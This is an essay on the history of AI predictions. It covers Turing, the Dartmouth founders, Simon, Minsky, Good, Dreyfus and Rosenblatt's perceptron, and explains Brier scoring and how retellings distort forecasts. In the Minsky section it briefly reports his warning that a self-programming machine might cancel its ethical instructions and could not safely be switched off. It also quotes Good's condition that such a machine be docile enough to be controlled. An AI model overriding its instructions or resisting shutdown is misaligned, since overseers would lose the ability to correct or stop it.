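# Past predictions about neural networks and scaling: what was said, what happened and what is remembered

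## What makes a prediction right, and how a retelling changes it

People have made predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. Many concern whether neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, could ever match human abilities. Some critics said these networks would run into hard limits, while a small group of researchers kept working on them and expected them to succeed. Other writers warned that a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous, whatever its design. Now that neural networks write software and prove theorems, people quote these old statements to decide whose current forecasts to believe.

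### Neural networks, symbolic AI and scaling

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a result, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network works through data, and after its errors the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the errors smaller. A network that learns to read handwriting this way contains no written rule for what a 7 looks like.

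Symbolic AI is the approach that builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules written by people, such as facts in the form of logical sentences. It suits a conjecture in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave AI its name. The four organisers supposed that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", in the words that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, quote from the proposal. Anyone who can describe a skill that precisely can also write it down as rules. (The conjecture did not rule out neural networks, and one of the organisers, Marvin Minsky, had used them a good deal.)

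Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise from networks of simple units that learn. Its supporters are called connectionists. They were never entirely separate from the researchers who favored written rules, and many researchers have combined the two approaches.

Scaling means improving a neural network by making it larger and training it with more data and computing power. The best-known example is the language model, a network that learns to predict text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Mucci, Finio and Downie (2024), in *The history of AI*, call that size unprecedented and note that the model could handle a wide range of language tasks without extensive further training. By comparison, the IBM 701, an early computer, had 73,728 bits of memory.

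Someone described as "right about neural networks" may have held any of several quite different beliefs. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers have fitted to link a network's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that scaling simple networks is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. A person can accept every measured scaling law and still reject the scaling hypothesis. A connectionist in the 1980s could expect learning networks to explain the mind without having any view on what a million times more computing power would do.

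### Why people cite old predictions

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). A newcomer to AI is in a similar position, because prominent researchers disagree about nearly everything that matters to the public. Armstrong and his co-authors see no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts by personal judgement. They recommend looking for objective signs instead, such as a good record of past predictions.

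People look at forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that worry about AI was distracting effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, from the world's poorest people and from animals. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews called that a plain mistake. Matthews now trusts the people who had predicted transformative AI "much, much more", but admits this is a blunt heuristic.

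Other people cite old predictions as a reason to trust a forecaster less. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the estimate by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI has roughly a 10% chance of ending human civilisation. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), part of Huang's evidence was that Hinton had predicted the complete replacement of radiologists within five years and had been absurdly wrong. Two weeks earlier, Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, had used the same failed prediction to argue against AI warnings.

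An obvious weakness of these arguments is that the old prediction and the new one concern different things. What happened to radiologists' jobs is little evidence about the risk of extinction. We also have to know what someone predicted, and how confidently, before their record can count for or against them.

### Four types of prediction

Armstrong and his co-authors count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement qualifies if someone who believes it should expect to see different things from someone who does not. They sort predictions into four types, and the examples below are theirs.

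- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone. An example is that an AI will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation, by 2000.
- Scenarios state what will follow if certain conditions hold. An example is that mass unemployment will follow if anyone creates an AI that matches human abilities, costs little to run and can be copied without difficulty.
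- Plans state that people who carry out a particular project will reach a particular goal, for instance that they can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- Issues and general statements (the paper's word is "metastatements") cover problems with an approach, claims of impossibility, and claims about the whole field. One example is that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Another is that AIs in general will show certain potentially dangerous behaviours.

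The types overlap. The Dartmouth proposal was a plan, but it also had a timetable. The organisers expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems within a summer.

A prediction's type determines how it can fail. A timeline fails if its date passes before the predicted event happens. Scenarios and plans are conditional predictions, so they can't be tested until someone meets the condition, and if nobody ever does, they are neither right nor wrong. A plan that someone tries and fails at is also hard to judge, because its author can always blame the execution. One working machine refutes a claim of impossibility, but no number of failed attempts can prove it, so a critic who says "never" can look right for decades and then be proved wrong by a single result.

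### Extracting a testable claim

Many famous statements about AI do not look like predictions. Some use vague terms. If an author predicts an AI "Omega point" in 2040, the reader has to work out from the text what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. Others make a philosophical argument without stating any observable consequence. The 2014 paper proposes finding the most reasonable version of such a claim that events could prove false, and judging that version.

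Their main illustration is a 1961 argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, which starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. In any formal system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence equivalent to "there cannot exist a proof of this sentence". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove that sentence, although the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that AI is impossible, because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, whereas a human supposedly can.

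Lucas's conclusion is very strong and almost impossible to check, because it puts no limit on what machines can do. Even if a machine did every job that people do, a defender of Lucas could still say that it lacked real intelligence. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore look for the intuition behind the argument, which seems to be that self-referential sentences cause real problems for anyone building an AI. From that they extract a weaker prediction, "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs", which engineers could find to be true or false.

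The next step is to look for hidden assumptions. Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, and Lucas's argument treats a machine as one that can prove everything provable within its logic. No real program or human can do that. Humans are also inconsistent, yet their contradictions don't make all their reasoning collapse. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that a program on a real computer is more like a logically perfect agent than like a person. That may be right or wrong, but it is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

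Extracting the prediction from an argument often leaves very little. Bruce Edmonds, whose work the paper also discusses, showed that no universal intelligence exists, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. This result is compatible with a program that performs better than any human in every situation a human will ever encounter, so it hardly constrains the future, even though it sounds like a proof against AI.

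Someone who wants a critic to look foolish can abuse the method by extracting the boldest reading of a claim, and an admirer can abuse it by extracting the safest. The paper cites Schopenhauer's satirical advice to debaters, which is to stretch an opponent's claim and narrow one's own. Even an honest extraction produces a sentence that the original author may disown, as Lucas well might. I don't think that is fatal, and the paper doesn't treat it as fatal either, but the extracted claim is a judge's reading and should stand next to the original words as written at the time. Armstrong and his co-authors disregard the predictor's later justifications because of hindsight bias, in which people unconsciously edit their memories until they seem to have been right all along.

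### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts stated as probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In the form now in common use, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

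| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

"She predicted it" could describe anyone in the table's lower rows, but people also say it of someone who gave the event a 30% chance and discussed it while others ignored it. A forecaster at 30% thought the event would probably not happen. If it happens, her score is 0.49, where lower is better. That is about twelve times the 0.04 of a forecaster who said 80%, and about half the 0.98 of one who said 1%. She deserves some credit for taking seriously a possibility that others had written off, but less than someone who expected it.

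Brier designed the score to reward honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *p* but announces *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², or (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggeration and timidity both make the expected score worse. Brier remarked that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the system by stating only certainties.

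A score also needs something to compare it with. Brier presented ten real forecasts for which rain fell on three occasions. They scored 0.19 on his original scale, which ran from 0 to 2 because it added the errors for "rain" and "no rain". A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Halving both figures gives the modern equivalents, 0.095 and 0.21.

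The writer Benjamin Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the result holds, the forecast's score is (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls the estimate "woefully off". But one bad score does not show that a forecaster is bad, because events with a true chance of 7% happen about one time in fourteen. It takes an average over many forecasts to tell poor judgement from bad luck.

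Most older predictions about AI came without probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Readers can only look to the wording for signs of how sure the author was, without assuming a level of confidence that the text doesn't support.

### Five ways a retelling alters a prediction

A retelling is a later account of a prediction, by its author or by others. Retellings are nearly always shorter than the original, which is fine as long as the same events would count as a miss under both versions. The list below gives five ways a retelling can change what counts as a miss. It is a working list for comparing originals with retellings and does not come from the forecasting literature. The examples use an invented forecaster, Marta Lind, who makes all her predictions in 2010.

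1. The reteller drops the date. Lind writes that by 2015 programs will answer most calls to customer service lines. This happens in 2026, and a magazine reports that Lind saw it coming.
2. The reteller drops the condition. Lind writes that if governments pay for a vast public archive of recorded speech, computers will transcribe conversation as well as typists do by 2020. No government pays. A critic later lists "perfect transcription by 2020" among Lind's failures.
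3. The reteller widens the claim. Lind writes that neural networks will overtake hand-written rules at reading postcodes. They do, and a colleague recalls that Lind always knew neural networks would win.
4. The reteller substitutes another claim. Lind writes that translation programs will never be good enough for anyone to buy. They sell by the million, until one of them garbles a prescription, and an interviewer introduces Lind as the person who warned that machine translation was unsafe.
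5. The reteller leaves out the author's misses. Lind makes twenty predictions and gives each a probability of 80%. Four come true, and the jacket of her next book lists those four.

The last example shows how much selection can matter. Lind's average Brier score is 0.04 on the four hits alone, which is excellent, but it is (4 × 0.04 + 16 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.52 over all twenty predictions. She would have done better by saying 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

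Dropping the date is probably the easiest of these changes to make without noticing. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes futurists who could at best claim that a quarter of their predictions had come true, after two to twenty times as long as they had expected. They often rounded this up to "the things I said would happen happened". The annual *State of AI Report* includes forecasts for the following twelve months and grades them strictly, on the principle that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That seems right for a one-year forecast. For a thirty-year forecast, an event that happens two years late is a much smaller error than one that never happens, and recording the delay is more informative than marking a hit or miss.

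Widening and substitution are easy to confuse. A widened claim still contains the original one, so Lind was still right about postcodes. With a substituted claim, the original may be false and the retelling true. Luu quotes a real case from outside AI. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that overcrowding and the weakened immune systems of starving people would spread disease, and he later claimed to have predicted the rise of AIDS. Luu passes on the journalist Dan Gardner's criticism that this was a stretch and that Ehrlich rarely admitted having been wrong about mass starvation.

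Careful writers alter predictions too. Armstrong and his co-authors begin their paper by crediting the mathematician Alan Turing with an estimate of "a 30% pass rate" on the Turing test by 2000. Two pages later, in their list of prediction types, they restate this as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". The second version keeps the date but omits the pass rate, the only part of the prediction that specified how well the machine had to do.

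## The founders of symbolic AI, I. J. Good and Hubert Dreyfus, 1950 to 1972

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with roughly a billion bits of storage could imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the two apart after five minutes. He predicted the available storage well, since a good desktop computer in 2000 had 128 megabytes of memory, or about a billion bits. But no program in 2000 could imitate a person that well. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a clear pass in 2025, when questioners in five-minute tests took GPT-4.5, a neural network they had told to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time. The forecast came true about twenty-five years late, with far more storage than Turing had allowed.

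Turing thought it might be better to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, so his forecast did not depend on hand-written rules. The founders of symbolic AI put more faith in exact description and promised results much sooner.

### The founders' deadlines

The Dartmouth organisers wanted ten people to spend two months of 1956 finding out how to make machines use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The meeting had at least one small success. Minsky proposed a few rules for proving theorems in geometry, and following them by hand led to an elegant proof that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. But machines took decades to acquire any of the four abilities in a general form.

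In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) also granted that existing computers might be too small and slow to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought capacity mattered less than programming, because nobody yet knew how to make full use of the machines that already existed. That looks at least half wrong now. GPT-3's parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up about 38 million times the memory of the IBM 701. But researchers also needed new ideas about training, not just more capacity.

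Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had better grounds for optimism than most, because they had helped to write Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which made four predictions for the next ten years.

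| Prediction for November 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will hold the world chess title, provided the rules let it compete | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s; by 2026 AI had solved far more famous problems |
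| A digital computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Has not happened |

Two of the rows involve some judgement. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov but never held the title, which is open only to people. Simon had made an exception for rules that barred computers, so his prediction was not wrong if read literally. The sensible reading is that a computer would beat the best human player, which took forty years instead of ten. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks. In the 1990s the composer David Cope's software wrote pieces in Bach's style that a concert audience mistook for Bach, but fooling an audience was not the test Simon and Newell set.

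People who retell the chess prediction often get its date wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that lists failed forecasts, counts the ten years from publication and gives 1968 as the deadline. A former colleague's recollection in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* places the speech in 1956 and calls it Simon's inaugural address as the society's president, although it keeps the proviso about the rules. The prediction failed by any of these dates. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) changes more by applying "a horizon of about 10 years" to the whole speech. Simon also said that machines would eventually handle every kind of problem that people have worked on, but he dated that only to "a visible future".

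Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program for proving geometry theorems, claimed in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Daniel Crevier repeated the claim in a 1993 history of AI, eight years after the deadline. As of December 2026, machines still cannot do all the work people can, although AI now does a good deal of skilled office work.

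### Minsky's three to eight years

The shortest forecast for general intelligence appeared in *Life* on 20 November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach had visited the Stanford Research Institute to see a wheeled robot that could find a block and push it off a platform. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would teach itself to genius level within months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

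Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him, a dispute Pamela McCorduck discusses in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. There is some reason to believe him. Darrach was a breathless reporter who credited the robot with thinking the same thought as himself, and he gave Turing's first name as Ronald. But he also wrote that he had checked the timetable with other researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful and suggested fifteen years. That would have meant 1985, which was also Simon's deadline. So even if Minsky never said "three to eight years", the milder forecast that Darrach attributed to other researchers failed too.

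Short retellings of the interview tend to keep only the three-to-eight-years line, which the web page *This week in The History of AI* uses as its headline. Most of what Minsky told Darrach about danger is rarely mentioned now. He said that a computer able to write its own programs might cancel the ethical instructions people had given it, and that nobody could safely switch off a system that ran a country's economy or defence. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he added. Readers who dismiss the forecast because they don't trust Darrach's quotations have the same reason to doubt that Minsky gave the warning.

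### Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, also expected machines to improve themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Gizmodo calls this passage "a simple and elegant proof" and says discussions of AI rarely leave it out.

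Good predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom includes this condition when he quotes Good in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced on Bookmate. The collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* on organism.earth ends the quotation just before the condition, so the prediction appears unconditional.

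Admirers who retell the explosion argument usually also leave out the date Good gave in the same paper. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. He gave no exact figure, but any probability above 50% gets a Brier score worse than 0.25. Critics still cite the date in lists of failures such as Boys Who Cried AI. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good traces the text to talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and a first draft in April 1963, so he had allowed about thirty-seven years.

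Good's views on how to build the machine are less well known. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he offered a "subassembly theory", adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, of how the brain physically represents meaning and memory. In Hebb's account, nerve cells that repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections until they form a group, or cell assembly, that can stay active and represent a perception or an idea. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to do a great many things in parallel and would probably use a very large artificial neural net. He suggested that tiny radio transmitters and receivers might supply the connections.

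Good described what is recognisably a neural network in the modern sense, with many simple units whose connections change with experience, and he expected it to be very large. His prediction of the method was much more accurate than his predicted date, though he did not foresee the training algorithms that made such networks work, or that engineers would get so far without a theory of the brain.

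Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", although safety writers often cite him on the danger of such machines. By 1998 he had changed his mind, writing that "survival" should probably be "extinction", according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013).

### What Dreyfus argued

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, hired him to assess the work of Newell and Simon. His brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, had made the contact, according to Brey (2001). The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Dreyfus saw the same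 history in game playing, problem solving and machine translation, where quick success on simple tasks and bold forecasts were followed by unexpected difficulty. In translation, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years and had mostly learned how complicated language is. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he surveyed, had not had an easy early success.

Dreyfus explained the pattern by arguing that people process information in ways that a digital computer cannot.

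- *Fringe consciousness* lets people use information without examining it item by item. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended before working through any moves, because the whole board affects where the player's attention goes.
- *Essence/accident discrimination* is the ability to see what matters in a problem. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had a program that planned logic proofs, but they had themselves sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before it started.
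- *Ambiguity tolerance* lets people understand a sentence without settling every possible meaning. Dreyfus borrowed an example from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel: in "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box, the pen must be a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work that out.

From this Dreyfus predicted how computers would fare at four kinds of intelligent activity. They could master rote association, such as learning nonsense syllables, and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses or draughts. They would make only limited progress with complex formal systems such as chess, Go and advanced mathematics. They could not manage everyday activities without exact rules, including ordinary language and the recognition of varied patterns. Progress on these would require computers of "an entirely different sort", of which the only known example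 was the human brain.

Modern systems have refuted much of this. Programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, and language models routinely handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. Dreyfus's short-term advice, to combine human judgement with machine calculation, has held up better. He predicted that a chess player who could use a computer to work through the possibilities would be a formidable opponent, and in 1998 Kasparov began playing matches with computer assistance.

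Dreyfus expanded the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He attributed four assumptions to AI researchers: that the brain works like a set of on-off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be written in formal terms, and that the world consists of separate facts. He rejected all four. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people understand situations because they have bodies, needs and a place in a culture. In the RAND paper, he had mentioned the body's importance only in a footnote and declined to defend the idea.

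### The chess dispute

In 1967 a chess program by Richard Greenblatt soundly beat Dreyfus in a game arranged by the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert. In the popular story, Dreyfus had earlier said that computers would never play chess. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, writes that the newsletter SIGART printed the game under a phrase from the RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that this was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction.

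Dreyfus was right about that sentence. It comes at the end of a survey of existing programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and Greenblatt's program came later. But the RAND paper also contains predictions about chess. Dreyfus wrote that if programmers kept refining the way their programs judged positions, the limits would eventually become "a matter of principle", and that attempts to treat chess like an informal activity were doomed. He allowed that a computer could in principle calculate chess to the end, and admitted that he could not set a limit on how well clever shortcuts might do. The retelling therefore reduces a qualified claim to a flat "never", and Dreyfus's defence omits the claims he did make about chess.

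His confidence also rose within the paper. About three-quarters of the way through, he wrote that the slowdown suggested the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". Twenty pages later, he wrote that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

Papert's reply is as combative as the original, but several of its points are sound. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener saying that chess programs could match textbook moves into the middle game, but left out Wiener's next sentence, that when they go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Dreyfus had also accused Simon of hiding the weakness of his chess program in an October 1962 article. Papert pointed out that the article described rules for human subjects to follow, not a computer program, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the existing programs mediocre four months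 later.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if existing machines had failed, he wrote, one could still ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. In later debates, this would be called an objection from scaling. But Papert was not a connectionist. He ridiculed the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, and he and Minsky were then writing a critical book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network.

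### Why the outsider did better than the experts

Armstrong and colleagues judged both records in 2014 and concluded that a sensible reader in the 1960s would have trusted the wrong side. The Dartmouth organisers had worked on computing from its early days, and some had built machines or programming tools. They had often turned hard problems into simple models and then improved them. Their proposal broke intelligence into parts and recognised that exhaustive search was inefficient. Computers could already do arithmetic that took people great skill, and nobody yet knew that understanding English would be much harder. In this account, the organisers wrongly thought that because they could capture part of a concept in a formal model, they could capture all of it.

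Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing who contradicted nearly everyone in the field. Armstrong and his co-authors nevertheless call his predictions "astoundingly prescient", because he expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of language and the importance of context and unconscious processing. They fault him for pushing his claims to extremes and for not foreseeing that AI researchers would find new methods. They quote Crevier, who wrote in 1993 that time had proved "some of Dreyfus's comments" accurate and that researchers might have acted on them sooner if his tone had been less aggressive.

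In 2014, Armstrong and his co-authors wrote that nobody had successfully completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. Machines have since learned to use language and solve hard problems, which improves the organisers' record on what was possible, but not on how soon or by what method. These advances also contradict the limit Dreyfus placed on digital computers, though his account of why hand-written rules would struggle has lasted well.

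### Was Dreyfus a prophet of deep learning?

Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, is the training of neural networks with many layers. Dreyfus had said that intelligence does not consist in following explicit rules, and deep learning succeeded without them. Published praise of him tends to stop short of saying that he foresaw it. You On AI Field Guide's *Alchemy and AI*, for example, calls his central claim "vindicated by the collapse of symbolic AI", which is fair to half of his argument. The 2026 copy of an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki credits him with a "skeptical and cautious assessment", which does not fit a paper that accused a whole field of near self-delusion.

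The best evidence for the stronger claim is a passage that Dreyfus quoted with approval from Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers. Shannon wondered whether pattern recognition and translation might need a computer that works naturally with patterns and "vague similarities", and whose individual components do not have simple, easily described functions. This describes a neural network fairly well. But Shannon was asking for a new type of computer, and Dreyfus took this to rule out existing digital computers, whereas modern neural networks are programs that run on digital chips.

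Dreyfus also rejected two routes towards neural networks, brain simulation and learning. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, but said that nobody knew the equations and that solving even the simplest would take prohibitively long. He argued that learning could not get around the difficulties of language, because learning a language already requires the human abilities that computers lack.

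Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had written that the most important kind of learning was still missing from pattern recognition, because no program could generate its own features, the traits by which it tells one pattern from another. Dreyfus replied that this was not the real problem. Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler had already written a program that generated and evaluated its own features, and Dreyfus thought it was still a rigid form of enumeration. Modern neural networks learn their own features during training, so on this point Selfridge and Neisser were closer to deep learning than Dreyfus was.

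When neural networks became popular again, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that researchers had abandoned them too early, partly because of a philosophical prejudice in favour of explicit rules. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body. They suggested that neural networks might simply be "getting a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had. Language models now generalise across a wide range of questions without bodies, so this doubt has also held up poorly.

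Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI impossible. This is true in a narrow sense, since in the 1960s he denied that digital computers could be intelligent but left open whether some other machine could. Armstrong and his co-authors disregard the later statement and rely on his 1965 text, in which Dreyfus wrote that researchers could do "nothing directly" towards building intelligent machines.

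## The perceptron and the story that one book ended it, 1958 to 1971

The perceptron was the most famous of the randomly connected machines that Papert ridiculed. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, devised it as a model of how a brain might learn to recognise what it sees, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for the work. His first important papers on it appeared in 1958. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines could not do. Many writers have since told the story that this one book ended research on neural networks for more than a decade.

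Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, compared that story with what researchers had published at the time and with his interviews of 42 people, including Minsky, Papert and several of their opponents. He held most of the interviews in the autumn of 1989, when neural networks were popular again and the interviewees had twenty years of hindsight. He could not interview Rosenblatt, who had died in 1971.

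### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt's group built the room-sized Mark 1 perceptron at the end of the 1950s. Fixed, mostly random wiring connected its "retina" of 400 light sensors to 512 association units, with up to 40 wires reaching each unit. An association unit fired if its incoming signals added up to its threshold. Adjustable connections led from the association units to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Motor-driven dials stored the weights of these connections.

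Only the weights leading to the response units changed during training. An operator showed the machine a pattern and compared its response with the correct one. If a response unit was correct, its weights stayed the same. If it stayed silent when it should have fired, the machine added a small fixed amount to the weight of every active connection leading to it. If it fired when it should have stayed silent, the machine subtracted the same amount. Each weight therefore changed by η(*d* − *o*)*v*, where η is the step size, *d* is the correct response, *o* is the actual response, and *v* is 1 for an active connection and 0 for an idle one.

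In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that this rule will find weights that give the right answer for every pattern, provided such weights exist. It will do so after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it starts from, as long as every pattern keeps reappearing. Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that he did not believe the claim at first. He then found that it was correct and "started to worry about what such a machine could not do".

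### What Rosenblatt claimed and what the newspapers printed

The Office of Naval Research presented the project to reporters in Washington in July 1958. Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704 computer. The program classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and was correct on 97. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". An Oklahoma newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

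A second *New York Times* article attributed a narrower forecast to Rosenblatt himself. He was reported as expecting later perceptrons to recognise people and call out their names, and to handle printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands. According to the article, instant speech translation between languages needed "only one more step of development", though a difficult one. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, a book that mixes poems with archive material, reproduce an exchange from *The New Yorker* in which a reporter asked what the machine could not do. Rosenblatt answered: love, hope, despair, "human nature, in short".

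In a 1959 paper, Rosenblatt called the perceptron a machine "capable of having original ideas", though he had conceded in a 1958 paper that it grouped figures by how much they overlapped on the retina, not by their shape. A square on the left and a square on the right share no points, so a simple perceptron could not learn from one that the other was also a square. The Washington demonstration therefore showed that the program could tell left from right, not that it could recognise squares.

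In his 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems. He wrote that two of them, separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations such as "inside", were "the most baffling impediments" to progress. He also complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

Short histories usually say that Rosenblatt made exaggerated claims and suffered for them. Olazaran thinks this is largely his opponents' version, and the record partly supports him, since the newspaper attributed its most extravagant sentence to the Navy. But Rosenblatt himself wrote of "original ideas" in his paper. He gave no date for his forecast about names, handwriting and translation, and neural networks now do all of these things. "One more step" was still a poor estimate, because good speech translation took more than half a century and required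 networks with many trained layers and far more computing power than anyone had in 1958.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky soon began a joint study of the perceptron's limits. Both later admitted that research funding was part of the reason. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" that did not seem to be making progress.

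The simplest limit appears when a single unit connected directly to two inputs must compute *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit multiplies the inputs by weights w1 and w2, adds the results, and outputs 1 only if the sum exceeds a threshold t. Each of the four possible input pairs then sets a condition on w1, w2 and t.

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t must be at least 0.
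- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w1 must be greater than t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w2 must be greater than t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w1 + w2 must be at most t.

If w1 and w2 are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 is greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot succeed.

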